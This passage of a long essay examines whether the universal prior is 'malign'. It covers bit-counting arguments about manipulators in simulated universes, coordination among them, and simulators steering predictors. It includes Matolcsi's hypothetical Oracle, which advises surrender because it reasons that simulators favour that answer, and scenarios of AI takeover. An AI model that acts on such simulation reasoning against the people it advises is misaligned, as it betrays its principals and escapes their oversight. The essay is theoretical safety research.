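| One bit a second for the age of our universe | 59 | 69 bits |
| A quadrillion messages of a million bits each | 70 | 80 bits |
| One bit every Planck time (about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds) for the age of our universe | 202 | 213 bits |

Manipulators can use a 213-bit code even if their total C is supposed to be only 60 bits, because the program can store a short rule that generates the code instead of storing every bit. For example, the rule "the first forty primes in binary" generates 248 bits. A row of 213 zeros has an even shorter rule, but a dead cell also prints zeros. The best code is therefore one that is easy to describe but hardly ever arises naturally.

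Several codes will fit that description, and the manipulators don't know which one a program is waiting for. They can send the message after one code, then again after another. A program waiting for the second code ignores the first transmission, so repeating the message takes more time but no extra bits.

Start codes don't reduce the loss from dilution, even if the manipulators send a different message for each target. If there are 2^50 targets, a program that prints the message for one of them has to wait for that message's start code and no other. Telling 2^50 codes apart takes 50 bits, which the program must contain. These are the same 50 bits that the manipulators lose by choosing a target at random.

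### Steiner's accounting

In 2022 the forum writer Charlie Steiner added up the length of a malign hypothesis of this kind and compared it with the honest one. Steiner had started out expecting a version of the dilution objection to succeed. Each hypothesis has three parts:

| Malign hypothesis | Honest hypothesis |
|---|---|
| A universe with unlimited computing power and focal points that its inhabitants can recognize | Our universe, perhaps a few hundred bits |
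| The rule for finding those points and reading data from them | The observer's design and the rule for reading its observations, under a few thousand bits for a simple computer |
| The start code, which singles out the observations to continue | A code that singles out this observer from all others of the same design |

Steiner expects the first row to be about even and the second to favour the manipulators slightly. Most of the difference comes from the third row. The honest hypothesis has to specify one observer out of everything in our universe with the same design, while the manipulators' start code only has to specify one user of the universal prior from all the users in all universes. Steiner splits the manipulators' selection into the bits that identify our universe and the bits that identify one user within it.

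If the prior is used only once in our universe, the second part of the start code, which picks out the user, is close to zero bits long. The start code is then about as long as a description of our universe. Steiner is confident that this is far shorter than the honest hypothesis's code for the observer, so the manipulators' hypothesis outweighs the honest one. If every observer of that design has used the prior, picking out one user takes as many bits as picking out one observer. The manipulators' hypothesis also needs bits to specify their own universe, so the prediction is probably safe. An exception is anyone who is easy to single out, such as the first person in a universe to use the prior for a crucial decision.

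This is the same saving from targeting as before. If one in every 2^S similar observers uses the prior, the manipulators' code is S bits shorter at this step.

Steiner also considers predictors whose data include the output of a machine that no program can imitate. Manipulators can't calculate that output, but they can prepare a continuation for every possible output, which adds one bit to the start code for each bit of output. All the other programs need as many extra bits, because they can't predict the output either.

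Steiner concluded, with about 85% confidence, that the universal prior is malign, but considered this mostly a curiosity because nobody can run the prior. However, Steiner's estimate for a single user seems to favor the manipulators too much. For the honest hypotheses, Steiner counts observers across all Everett branches, which is why the observers' codes are so long. A single user would also exist in a vast number of branches, each with slightly different data, and the start code has to pick out the right one.

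A commenter doubted that the first item on the malign side takes few bits to specify, because the inhabitants need an enormous amount of usable computing power. Steiner pointed out that a very short program can run every other program, by taking one step of the first, then one step each of the first and second, and so on. The commenter replied that the manipulators must finish their computation before the focal point where they mean to write. That would be a serious difficulty if the channel starts at a fixed time, but it matters less if the program waits for a start code, since the manipulators can take as long as they like before sending it.

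### Cohen's symmetry argument

In his exchange with Christiano, Cohen argued that this ranking cannot help, because nothing inside a universe is evidence about how a program reads it. He pictured a Turing machine that computes the inhabitants and their physics on its work tapes and prints on a separate output tape, which it can write to but never read. What it prints has no effect on the work tapes, so the inhabitants could study their universe forever without learning anything about the output.

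The printing instructions are also independent of the instructions that run the physics. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0 there instead. If the inhabitants care only about making the next bit a 1, every action is as likely to produce a 0 as a 1, so they have no reason to choose one action over another.

In Cohen's example, there are 80 printing instructions, each equally likely to be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". There are 3^80 possible combinations, so specifying one takes about 127 bits, and the inhabitants can't guess it better than chance, however intelligent they are. A beacon that stands out to them because it matters in their physics doesn't help either, since the printing instructions may have nothing to do with what matters there.

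Cohen also thought that the output of a channel that carries a lot of weight was least likely to come from a simple place. If it did, a much simpler machine could probably have printed the same bits. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to reflect the most complicated features of their world, which would take a lot of resources to change.

Finally, Cohen objected to the assumption that agents would make a wild guess anyway, adding just a few bits to the program's length. An agent that doesn't know how its actions affect the output has little reason to pick a theory at random and then spend resources as though it were true. If the program has to override sensible behaviour at every step, the agents' intelligence contributes almost nothing.

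Cohen granted that the agents would have some influence. A world's output is probably simple relative to the world itself, so if the agents write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, that string becomes a little more likely to appear in the output. Simple alterations of the string become more likely by nearly as much.

### Why a misread message does not backfire

Christiano replied that the manipulators want to raise the total weight of programs that print the predictor's data followed by a 1, compared with those that print the same data followed by a 0. They aren't trying to make their own machine print a 1. A rule that misreads their message also gets the data wrong, so the predictor discards it.

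Suppose the predictor has seen 0110 and the manipulators want it to expect a 1. They send 01101 as a series of photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. They don't know which frequency the program reads as which:

| Reading rule | What the program prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 01101 | Matches the data and predicts a 1 |
| Reversed | 10010 | Eliminated at the first bit |

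The reversed rule would push the prediction the other way only if it printed 01100, which it doesn't. The manipulators lose half their weight, or 1 bit, and all the remaining weight pushes the prediction in the direction they wanted.

Cohen's symmetry holds only before the predictor has any data. Christiano agreed that nobody inside a program can change the fraction of all sequences that start with a 1. The predictor's observations break the symmetry because they favour the rules that read the message correctly. For this to help the manipulators, they must have worked out what the predictor has observed, since a message that got the data wrong would fail under either rule.

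Not knowing the reading rule therefore adds bits to the manipulators' C, and it could add many. If they had to guess among 3^80 equally likely sets of instructions, it would add 127 bits. In the worked example, where the honest hypothesis takes 150 bits, they would then lose even if dilution added only 50. Cohen's revised estimate is 25 bits, which would be a much smaller handicap.

The honest hypothesis also has to specify a reading rule, and Christiano thinks this takes far more bits than specifying the manipulators' channel. To illustrate, he supposed that 2^(−1000) of all the ways of adding an output to some physics read one particular camera, and that 2^(−600) of them read the highest-energy events in the universe. Manipulators choose their channel with a program's reading rule in mind, whereas the people who built the camera had no idea how a program might read it. The only advantages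 Christiano saw for the camera were that it comes earlier in history and that the world around it contains fewer other interesting things for a program to read.

Both figures are invented, and a gap of 400 bits doesn't guarantee that the manipulators win, because they still have to choose the right data to write and want to write it. If the two universes took the same number of bits to specify, the manipulators would win only if dilution and the need for the right motives together used up fewer than 400 bits.

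### A test in the Game of Life

Christiano suggested testing the disagreement on the Game of Life. His example is a universe that runs on the game's rules and contains both a camera and a civilization of manipulators. The camera's recording is stored on something like a hard drive, which is an intricate pattern of cells that moves across the grid. To print the recording, a program has to find the drive, follow it, and translate arrangements of cells into 0s and 1s. This takes a lot of code beyond what the program needs to run the game.

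The manipulators can put the same data into one cell, so that its state at regular intervals spells out the message. They can also choose a cell that is easy to specify. If the universe began with a pattern in an 8-by-8 box, as in Xu's estimate, picking a cell from the box takes at most 6 bits, compared with 200 bits for picking a cell by its coordinates from a 2^100-by-2^100 grid. They also have to guess the interval, but even a million equally likely intervals add only 20 bits.

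Cohen's premise holds in this universe, because the grid looks the same to its inhabitants whichever cell the program prints. But they don't need to observe the reading rule to know that "the first live cell" takes fewer bits to specify than "the magnetized patches on that drive". Cohen accepted that some reading rules need more of the machine's internal states than others, so the rules are not equally likely, and the inhabitants can do better than a blind guess.

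The example also answers Cohen's point about simple places. If no one interfered, a cell in the original box would print something dull, which a simpler program could probably print too. The cell prints a camera feed from another universe only because someone puts the feed there. A simpler program with no one in it would need another source for those complicated bits.

Life is unusually convenient for manipulators, though, and Christiano called the example unrealistic. It has an exact grid, a definite place where everything started, and no end. Our universe doesn't seem to have begun at a central point, and its inhabitants might disagree about which places a short program would name. If a billion channels were equally plausible and they could write on only one, C would rise by 30 bits.

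### The builders do not want to meet

Abitbol quotes Schelling's view that people can often coordinate "if each knows that the other is trying to do the same". Schelling's players win or lose together, but someone who builds a predictor gains nothing by being found, and would prefer that no manipulator guessed which machine the predictor uses.

This only weakens the analogy, because people's choices converge even when they aren't trying to coordinate. Abitbol describes an experiment in which Judith Mehta and colleagues told some participants just to pick an answer and others to try to match a partner. Those who were just picking still matched more often than chance would predict, although less often than those who were trying. A builder who takes the first convenient machine is like the people who were just picking. Manipulators with enough computing power can also simulate builders and see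 what they choose, which Schelling's players couldn't do. They therefore don't need to share the builders' culture to know what seems obvious to builders.

A builder who knows about the danger wants the choice of machine to be hard to guess, so it makes sense to avoid any machine that stands out, or to draw one at random. This removes some of the advantage the manipulators get from guessing. But the builder can hide only the choice of machine. On any machine, some reading rules will have short descriptions, and the prior will include them even if the builder doesn't want anyone to write where they read.

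## Do competing civilizations gain by dividing the targets among themselves?

The manipulators in the universal prior live in many different universes, so no single civilization has to cover every target. In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's argument, the sceptic who pointed out how much manipulators have to guess also suggested that a large enough group could split up the guesses so that at least one member is right. The members could trade with one another so that they act as one. Every predictor would then have a civilization devoted to it.

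### Dividing the targets adds no weight

Suppose there are 2^50 equal targets and 128 civilizations with equal weight. In the worked example, manipulators as a whole take 60 bits to specify, so each of these civilizations takes 67. Each civilization can cover every target, or each can take a different 1/128 of them.

| | All cover every target | Each covers its own 1/128 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to specify one civilization | 67 | 67 |
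| Bits it loses to dilution | 50 | 43 |
| Its total on our target | 117 | 110 |
| Civilizations that cover our target | 128 | 1 |
| Total for all of them together | 110 | 110 |

If competing civilizations divide the targets so that each covers one in 128, each loses 7 fewer bits on every target it covers. But only one in 128 civilizations then covers our predictor. The programs containing the others fail to match our predictor's data and drop out, which cancels the 7-bit gain. The same happens in Cohen's case, where civilizations each pick one of a hundred predictors.

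The result doesn't depend on the civilizations being equal. Let w_i be the weight of civilization i, and let q_i(x) be the share of its effort that it gives to target x. The pooled weight on x is

W(x) = Σ w_i × q_i(x)

Each civilization's shares add up to at most one, so the pooled weights on all targets add up to at most Σ w_i, which is 2^(−C). An agreement to divide the targets can move weight from one target to another, but it can't raise this limit.

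The sceptic found it shocking that a group could be large enough for one member to guess right while even its most complicated member was simpler than the real universe. This worry is partly sound, because giving each of 2^50 targets its own civilization requires 2^50 civilizations, and fewer than 2^50 programs are shorter than 50 bits. The bits that civilizations save by specializing are therefore added back in the length of their programs. Those programs can still be shorter than the honest hypothesis. In the example, they take about 110 bits and the honest hypothesis takes 150.

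Specializing does add weight if predictors use different machines, because w_i then depends on the predictor. Suppose one civilization takes 20 bits on machine U and 40 on machine V, and another takes 40 on U and 20 on V. If both divide their effort equally between a predictor that uses U and one that uses V, together they reach each predictor at about 21 bits. If each concentrates on the predictor where it takes 20 bits, the total for each predictor is 20 bits. With a million machines instead of two, the gain could be 20 bits. However, S already includes this gain, because it is the saving from favourable machines. The civilizations also don't need an agreement to get it, since each already has reason to aim where its weight is greatest.

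Dividing the targets might help more by saving computing power. A civilization that studies 1/128 of the targets can use 128 times as much computation on each. Better simulations would reduce the small errors that add up over a long camera feed. Civilizations that can already simulate every target well would gain nothing from this, but it could be decisive for those with less computing power.

Division would also matter to a predictor that uses only the single most probable program instead of adding up all the survivors. In the 2019 discussion of an AI design, Cohen pointed out that manipulators in different programs can't team up against such a predictor. With 2^85 targets, a civilization of 67 bits that covers all of them needs 152 bits for each one, and loses to an honest hypothesis of 150 bits. If 128 such civilizations divide the targets, the one that covers ours needs 145 bits and wins.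 Christiano doubted that relying on one program gives much protection. He thought it was roughly the same as drawing a program at random from the prior, because the winner would just happen to be slightly more compressible than the rest.

For the universal prior itself, manipulators with too little weight still do best if they all concentrate on the same few targets. Those with more than enough weight win whether or not they divide the targets among themselves.

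### Acting only some of the time

Coordination can't increase the manipulators' total weight, but it can reduce the resources they use. Christiano points out that even a single civilization can use fewer resources by deciding at random whether to attempt manipulation at all. The table extends his example, in which manipulators start with a thousand times the weight of the honest hypothesis.

| Probability of acting | Bits given up | Odds of malign to honest | Malign share |
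|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | Even | 50% |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |

By acting 1% of the time, they pay a hundredth of the cost on average and keep 91% of the influence.

Cohen doubted that choosing randomly between two policies could be worth more than the better of the two. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $100 and you aren't willing to pay that much. You could buy them with a probability of 1%, which would cost only $1 on average, but you would also get the shoes only 1% of the time.

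That is right when the result depends only on which policy the coin selects. Christiano replied that the predictor's beliefs depend on the probabilities themselves. The universal prior includes both the branches where the civilization acts and the branches where it doesn't, so acting half as often halves the weight of its message. But the prediction depends on how that weight compares with the honest hypothesis's. When the message has far more weight, halving it hardly changes the prediction. Similarly, tax inspectors can deter most fraud by auditing a few returns in a hundred, because taxpayers respond to the chance of an audit.

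Christiano concludes from this that if manipulators are X bits ahead of the honest hypothesis, a sceptic has to argue that they would act in fewer than 2^(−X) of worlds. In the worked example with 2^50 targets, manipulators are 40 bits ahead, so they could act in only one world in a billion and still have about 99.9% of the probability.

### Rivals for the same prediction

Christiano named an exception to this, the case where many other civilizations are trying to control the same sequence. A civilization's influence then depends mostly on its weight compared with theirs.

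Suppose 100 rivals want different things from one prediction, and each has a thousand times the weight of the honest hypothesis. If they all act with certainty, each gets about 1% of the probability. If they all hold back and act only 1% of the time, each still gets about 1% but gives up a hundredth as much for it. If only one rival acts with certainty, it gets about 50%, and if only one holds back, its share falls to about 0.01%. So long as influence is worth what they give up for it, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by acting with certainty whatever the others do, but they all do worse than if they had all held back.

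Christiano thinks manipulators would be reasonably likely to avoid the waste by making bargains early in their history. They would then use only the resources needed for manipulators together to outweigh everyone else.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how civilizations could share influence as well as effort. Xu is responding to the objection that opposed aims would cancel out, so nobody would bother to interfere. If 100 universes have equal influence and different preferences, each could exert its influence with 1% probability. Each would then get, on average, a hundredth of the resources at stake, which might be worthwhile if those resources are vast.

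How well the lottery works depends on where the randomness comes from. If a civilization draws its lot using random bits from the program that computes it, the prior contains every outcome of the draw. Each of the 100 rivals then acts in some branches, so the predictor faces the same 100 groups pushing in different directions, each with a hundredth of its former weight. Manipulation takes fewer resources than it did without the lottery, but the lottery hasn't selected a single civilization to influence the predictor.

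To choose one civilization for a target, each civilization's draw has to come out the same way in all of its branches. If 100 civilizations draw separately, each with a 1% chance of acting, there is a 37% probability that none acts, a 37% probability that exactly one does, and a 26% probability that two or more do and interfere with each other. A shared draw would be better, in which every civilization runs the same calculation on a description of the target to get a number from 1 to 100, and only the civilization with that number acts.

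If each of 100 civilizations concentrates on its own hundredth of the targets, the total weight on each target is the same as if all 100 had covered the whole list, but all of that weight now pushes the prediction in one direction. The civilizations have to agree on who is taking part, who has which number, and what calculation assigns the targets. Equal shares make sense only for civilizations of about equal weight, since a much heavier one could do better on its own.

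Xu suspects that close rivals are rare, because a universe's weight falls off exponentially with the length of its program. If four competing universes have programs of 50, 55, 60 and 65 bits, the simplest has about 97% of their combined weight. Their civilizations may also care about different decisions. However, longer programs are more numerous. If there were 32 times as many inhabited universes at 55 bits as at 50, the two groups would have equal weight. Xu also considers whether a winning civilization could extend its lead by sending messages from the universes it has taken over, and thinks the effect might be quite strong or might be nothing.

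Rivals can also live in the same universe. A commenter on Xu's post expected an "intergalactic war over what string to output", because people's values tend to put them in conflict with their neighbours. Xu thought such a war unlikely, citing acausal trade and the exponential penalty. Rivals in the same universe can also coordinate more easily than those in separate ones, because they can negotiate directly, watch what the others write, and share the output channels.

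### Would enough civilizations take part?

One participant in the 2018 discussion thought manipulators might not find the effort worthwhile, because they would have to simulate all kinds of universes to gain a small influence shared with opponents in universes about as simple as their own. They might prefer to use their computers for something else they valued, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

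Christiano answered that this can't make the prior safe. If few civilizations manipulate it, each gets a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join in. He accepted that at some point more manipulation would stop being worthwhile, but argued that by then manipulators would have a large majority of the probability, so the prior would already be malign.

A simple model shows what he has to assume. Let V be the value to a civilization of controlling a prediction completely, and let c be the cost of adding as much weight as the honest hypothesis has. If manipulators already have m times the honest weight, a newcomer gets V/(m + 1) for every c it spends. Civilizations keep joining until those two amounts are equal, at

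m = V/c − 1

If the value of control, V, is a thousand times the resources manipulation takes, c, manipulators end up with 99.9% of the probability. If V is one and a half times c, they end up with a third, and if V is less than c, nobody attempts manipulation. They get a majority only if V is more than twice c. The argument therefore works if V is much larger than c, but it can't establish that it is.

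Xu suggests that a civilization might spend less effort per universe by trying to influence many, because working out how others use the prior takes roughly the same effort however many it targets. This saving would be smaller if some predictors' choices depend on precise historical details, since each of those predictors would need its own computationally demanding simulation.

Manipulators could also be a majority without agreeing on anything. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comment in which Wei Dai imagines a predictor that expects different simulators to interfere in many directions. Such a predictor would have good reason to study how those directions are distributed rather than assume they balance out.

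### Agreement without contact

Civilizations in separate universes can't exchange messages or punish anyone who breaks an agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes when they might cooperate anyway. They have to be similar enough that what one does is strong evidence about what the others do. They also need different goals, so that they can gain from trade. Each would then pursue a mixture of everyone's goals in its own universe, and would take its own willingness to do so as evidence that the others were doing the same. The idea goes back to Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 used the term "superrationality" for the reasoning by which two identical agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld extended it to other universes in 2017.

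A manipulator who reasons like this expects similar rivals to reach the same decision. It therefore compares a world in which everyone holds back with one in which everyone acts with certainty, rather than considering what it could gain by acting with certainty while its 99 rivals hold back. In the example, it gets 1% of the influence in both worlds, but holding back takes a hundredth of the resources.

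Whether an agent accepts this reasoning depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory, in its usual form, counts only what an action causes, and a civilization can't affect choices made in another universe. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action reveals about others. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were deciding for everyone who runs the same decision procedure. Xu uses this theory to explain why civilizations in the lottery wouldn't cheat.

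*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) argues that a causal decision theorist won't cooperate with agents it can't affect, and that those agents would be foolish to cooperate with it. The paper describes a hypothetical, mystical "brand X" that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other, but not with bearers of an otherwise identical brand Y. No such brand exists, but agents who can commit themselves in advance could get the same result.

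Manipulators might likewise form several blocs, each cooperating only with its own members, but they would still face the problem of a rival that doesn't limit how often it acts. A bloc of 99 could reduce such an outsider's share from 50% to 9% if each member acted 10% of the time instead of 1%. The members would then use ten times as many resources, and they would have to know that the outsider existed.

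The sceptic in the 2018 discussion found it hard to believe that the members of such a group could act together, because they have no observations of the outside world, not even of which outcomes are desirable there. The sceptic expected their influence to look like random noise, with agents who want different things pushing in different directions. They would push in the same direction only if their preferences were similar enough that none of them refused to trade and settle on an average.

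The lack of observations seems to hinder cooperation less than it hinders the guesses themselves. Superrational agents can cooperate without observing one another if they have good reason to think that they reason alike. Manipulators could look for such reasons by simulating other civilizations, which they have to do anyway to find their targets. But two civilizations can't both run complete simulations of each other. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists this kind of coordination among the obstacles manipulators face. Wyeth points out that civilizations in computable universes can't consult the exact universal prior, which may make it hard for them to reason about each other. A civilization with enormous computing power could perhaps check what one with less had decided, while the one with less would have to guess.

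Christiano is more optimistic about cooperation and expects civilizations to agree to use their influence to serve compromise values, but acknowledges that this is a minority view. A compromise might even include the people whose predictor they manipulate. In the "hail mary" case, Xu suggests that the goals humanity gets from the prior might contain some fraction of human values if arguments about acausal trade hold. A commenter objected that nothing in the plan favours agents who trade over agents who don't, and Xu agreed that the possibility of trade was a separate observation.

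In a reply below *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth suggests that even if manipulators fail to coordinate, their values may have enough in common to "push in a common direction". For example, manipulators who disagree about everything else would all lose their influence if the predictor stopped using the universal prior, so they would all want it to predict that stopping would have bad results.

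## Does spreading protect a predictor that reasons about its simulators instead of running them?

A real predictor can't run the universal prior, so it can't compute a whole universe and read what the inhabitants write. It might still work out that such inhabitants probably exist, and that some of them would simulate predictors like itself to influence them. If it concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations, it will predict whatever the simulators are likely to show it next, and they will have influenced it without anyone running the program that computes their universe.

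In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor argues that a program could do this reasoning with little computation. In Taylor's example, people feed a predictor some sensor data and ask what a person in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. Aliens with copies of our planet could influence the answer given on those copies. Taylor points out that a prior that penalizes long running times might not exclude this possibility, even though it involves a much larger world, because a program doesn't have to represent that world. It can reason abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is in an alien zoo, and this reasoning could be both short and fast.

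A commenter asked how the program would know what to predict without simulating the aliens. They also couldn't see how a planet under alien control would get more weight than an ordinary Earth, unless there were many such planets, each with about the same weight.

For a predictor that reasons about its simulators, how much spreading weakens the manipulators depends on how many simulated copies of its situation there are for each real one, with copies that are simpler to specify counting for more. Taylor's aliens still have to guess the data that came before the prediction, so they have to spread their copies over many guesses.

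### The Holy One and the milkmaid

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Xu's post and favours infra-Bayesian physicalism, illustrates the danger with a story. You wake up without memories, surrounded by wizards who have summoned you. They call you the Holy One and ask you to repair a weakness in their cosmos before monsters come through it. You want to help, and you soon understand their world better than its scholars do, but you can't explain why you are the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

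You develop "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to do. It suggests that many civilizations would simulate your world from the Holy One's point of view, using the simplest parts of their physics that they can control. Their aim would be to make you conclude that you are in such a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains the laws of your world no better than the ordinary hypothesis does, but it explains very well why you are the Holy One. You decide that the simulators are your true summoners and set out to serve them.

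Kosoy concludes that the details of Solomonoff induction aren't essential. A predictor is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to do metacosmology, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. A predictor that uses such hypotheses needs to explain why it has these observations and not someone else's.

A commenter asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the simulators' story after enough study, and if not, why a smart AI would. Kosoy answered that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. The Holy One has good reason to suspect a simulation, but attackers have no obvious reason to target a milkmaid. The Holy One's importance again saves the simulators bits, because if they care about nobody else there, they need hardly any to pick out the Holy One.

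The commenter also found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this sort. Kosoy attributed this to how little we know about metacosmology, and gave the hypothetical example of metacosmology explaining the exact values of some physical constants when nothing else could. Such an explanation would be strong evidence, but nobody has produced one.

### Whom would simulators choose?

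David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior can be left out of the argument almost entirely. Matolcsi imagines an honest, superintelligent Oracle that advises humanity during a dispute with neighbouring aliens. People ask it whether their president will be more satisfied in ten years if they go to war or if they give in to the aliens' demands for territory.

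War is the better choice by ordinary reasoning. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations would take very little computation, so there could be millions of such simulations for every real decision of this importance. The simulators would probably be trying to influence real Oracles. The Oracle also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values are. It therefore recommends giving in, because simulators would probably show a satisfied president to an Oracle that did so.

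A farmer on a planet the aliens take over asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard.

Simulators in this story choose important moments to simulate and leave out everything the Oracle can't observe. Both choices help them overcome dilution, since the first leaves fewer situations to cover and the second means each copy takes less computation. If simulating an isolated Oracle took a billionth of the computation of simulating Earth, the simulators could make a billion times as many copies with the same computers.

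Matolcsi also applies this to ordinary life. Matolcsi thinks someone writing about simulations is likely to be in a small simulation of that moment, because simulators might be especially interested in how young civilizations think about the subject, but puts the probability below 50% for someone on a beach.

The Oracle doesn't need to know exactly who is simulating it. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would benefit if humanity gave power to an AI that estimated their various values and served them. But the story also only works if the Oracle is right about why people run simulations. When a commenter objected that arguments like this are too informal to trust, Matolcsi defended the general argument that we are in a simulation but had little confidence in the rest, including the idea that most simulated Oracles exist to influence real ones.

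### Counting the copies

Suppose simulators make n copies for each real situation of some general kind, such as an Oracle advising on a war. Let r(x) be the share of the real situations in which the predictor has exactly the data x, and let q(x) be the share of the copies with those data. If all copies and real situations have equal weight, the odds of simulated to real for a predictor with data x are

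n × q(x)/r(x)

If the simulators distribute their copies across situations in the same proportions as those situations really occur, q and r cancel. The odds are then n to 1, whether there are a hundred possible situations or 2^900. Spreading protects the predictor only if the simulators put many of their copies in situations that rarely or never occur. With a million copies for each real situation, they can lose about 20 bits this way before the odds fall to even.

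In a discussion below Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Nate Soares argued that manipulators would lose far more by spreading their influence. The post proposes that if humanity survives the development of AI, it should simulate AIs that have just taken over a planet and reward those that spare its inhabitants. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations might then spare us too.

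Soares objected that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to simulate. He compared the problem to a gas that started in one corner of a chamber and has spread out to fill it. You can easily generate a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if you ran physics backwards. Likewise, survivors who can't compute history from the Big Bang would mostly simulate AIs that no real history produces.

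Matolcsi replied that the AI can't compute history from the beginning either, so it doesn't know whether its planet's gravity or its creator's name could occur in a real history. These details are equally surprising whether or not it is in a simulation, so it should ignore them and consider only how many takeovers are real and how many are simulated. For example, suppose life keeps control of AI in half of all histories, and simulates two takeovers in each of them. Out of 100 histories, there are 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is in a simulation.

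Soares and Matolcsi disagree about r(x): Soares uses the true share of real situations, while Matolcsi uses the AI's estimate of that share. Suppose there are 2^100 equally common real situations, but simulators spread their copies over 2^150 plausible ones, including all the real ones. The total number of copies is about a million times the number of real situations.

| What the predictor can work out | r(x) it uses | q(x) | Odds of simulated to real |
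|---|---|---|---|
| Which situations really occur | 2^(−100) | 2^(−150) | 1 to a billion |
| Only which situations are plausible | 2^(−150) | 2^(−150) | A million to 1 |

Spreading protects a predictor only if the predictor can recognize the simulators' mistakes. One with limited computing power can't, so it could be more vulnerable than an ideal predictor.

Soares disagreed, arguing that an AI would assume that its observations have a simple explanation, and therefore that it belongs to an orderly history, even if it couldn't check. He admitted that this step felt like an inelegant hack, and that we lack a theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason. The step also seems to leave the counting unresolved, since any AI the survivors did simulate would make the same assumption. Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet on what outside judges would decide, and Soares was willing to take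 it.

Another commenter suggested that mistakes would compensate for one another. If survivors in one history try to simulate our AI and get it wrong, they may have simulated an AI from a different history, and that history's survivors may have accidentally simulated ours. This works only when the mistaken simulation matches a situation that really occurs somewhere.

Rival simulators can also change the odds of being in a particular simulator's simulation. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that has taken over can run its own simulations, in which sparing the inhabitants brings no reward. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving and would run 1,000 simulations if it did. If each AI that takes over runs about 10,000, a young AI has only about a 0.1% chance of being in one of humanity's simulations.

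### Are a trillion copies better than one?

The universal prior gives a copy less weight the more bits it takes to specify. A trillion copies that take 240 bits each have about the same combined weight as a single copy that takes 200. Matolcsi notes that simulators might therefore need only one simulation in a place that is very easy to describe, rather than the many that the simpler argument has them run.

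Matolcsi finds it "very wacky" to weight moments like this. A friend who believes in it, whom Matolcsi quotes, said that making the hottest object in the known universe was surely "a great benefit to our souls". The idea is that an experience near something so conspicuous takes fewer bits to specify. But if the universe is infinite, we need some way to weight moments, because otherwise we would be comparing infinitely many copies with infinitely many originals.

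### Is approximate knowledge enough?

Agents inside a computable program can't simulate users of the exact universal prior, as nostalgebraist objected in 2024, but Matolcsi considers this irrelevant to the simpler argument. In that argument, the simulators can live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what they would do.

This removes the need for anyone to compute the uncomputable, but each side still has to predict an approximate reasoner that is trying to predict it. In the discussion of their post, nostalgebraist worried that each layer of this reasoning would be a cruder approximation than the last, and that the errors might not stay small. A commenter answered that chess programs can choose good moves even if they treat moves deeper in the game as random. Another commenter gave the example of several people who are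 each given different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. If you know which facts each person has, and that they are all good at geometry, you can tell who will succeed without simulating anyone's thoughts.

These examples show that approximate knowledge can be enough when errors in the deeper layers don't matter much, but not that this is true of simulators. One participant expected the loop to turn any message into noise, since an agent that sees a prediction of its own action can do the opposite. The reply was that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with being predicted, a prediction still conveys 99 bits. The participant conceded that predictions could be informative in some such cases, but wanted a mathematical model of this one, which nobody had.

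nostalgebraist also questioned who the victims would be. If everyone lives in a computable universe and wonders which one, the manipulators can fall for the same trick. They would all be better off if nobody tried it, and agents who reason alike might coordinate on leaving each other alone. A commenter replied that some predictors might be too naive to take part, because their designers built them to find their most probable location and act on it without asking who wanted them to believe it. The two agreed that there might be few of these. In that case, manipulators would have little reason to simulate anyone.

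### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gives simulators substantial weight, we should take them seriously too, so they aren't really attacking it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025), Wyeth partly gave up this view after conversations with Kosoy, Sam Eisenstat and others. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this, so it assigns low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensor, and simulators can exploit that.

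Wyeth compares the result to an argument for God. In that argument, you are a thinking being when you could have been a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and cares about you, in which case you should do what it wants. Wyeth used to think Occam's razor defeats such arguments, but now thinks Solomonoff induction gives them more weight than we might.

But Wyeth still has reservations, because the predictor has to reason about simulators in another universe, which is hard and presumably has to be approximate. The simulators also lose weight over time, because whenever an important moment passes without interference, the predictor can discard the hypotheses that predicted interference then. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so these moments eventually become rare, and the predictor should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. Wyeth allows that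 this could take many years. Wei Dai suggests that simulators could avoid losing weight by stopping each simulation soon after they interfere and starting a new one from the real predictor's latest state. They would have to keep track of the real predictor's observations to do this.

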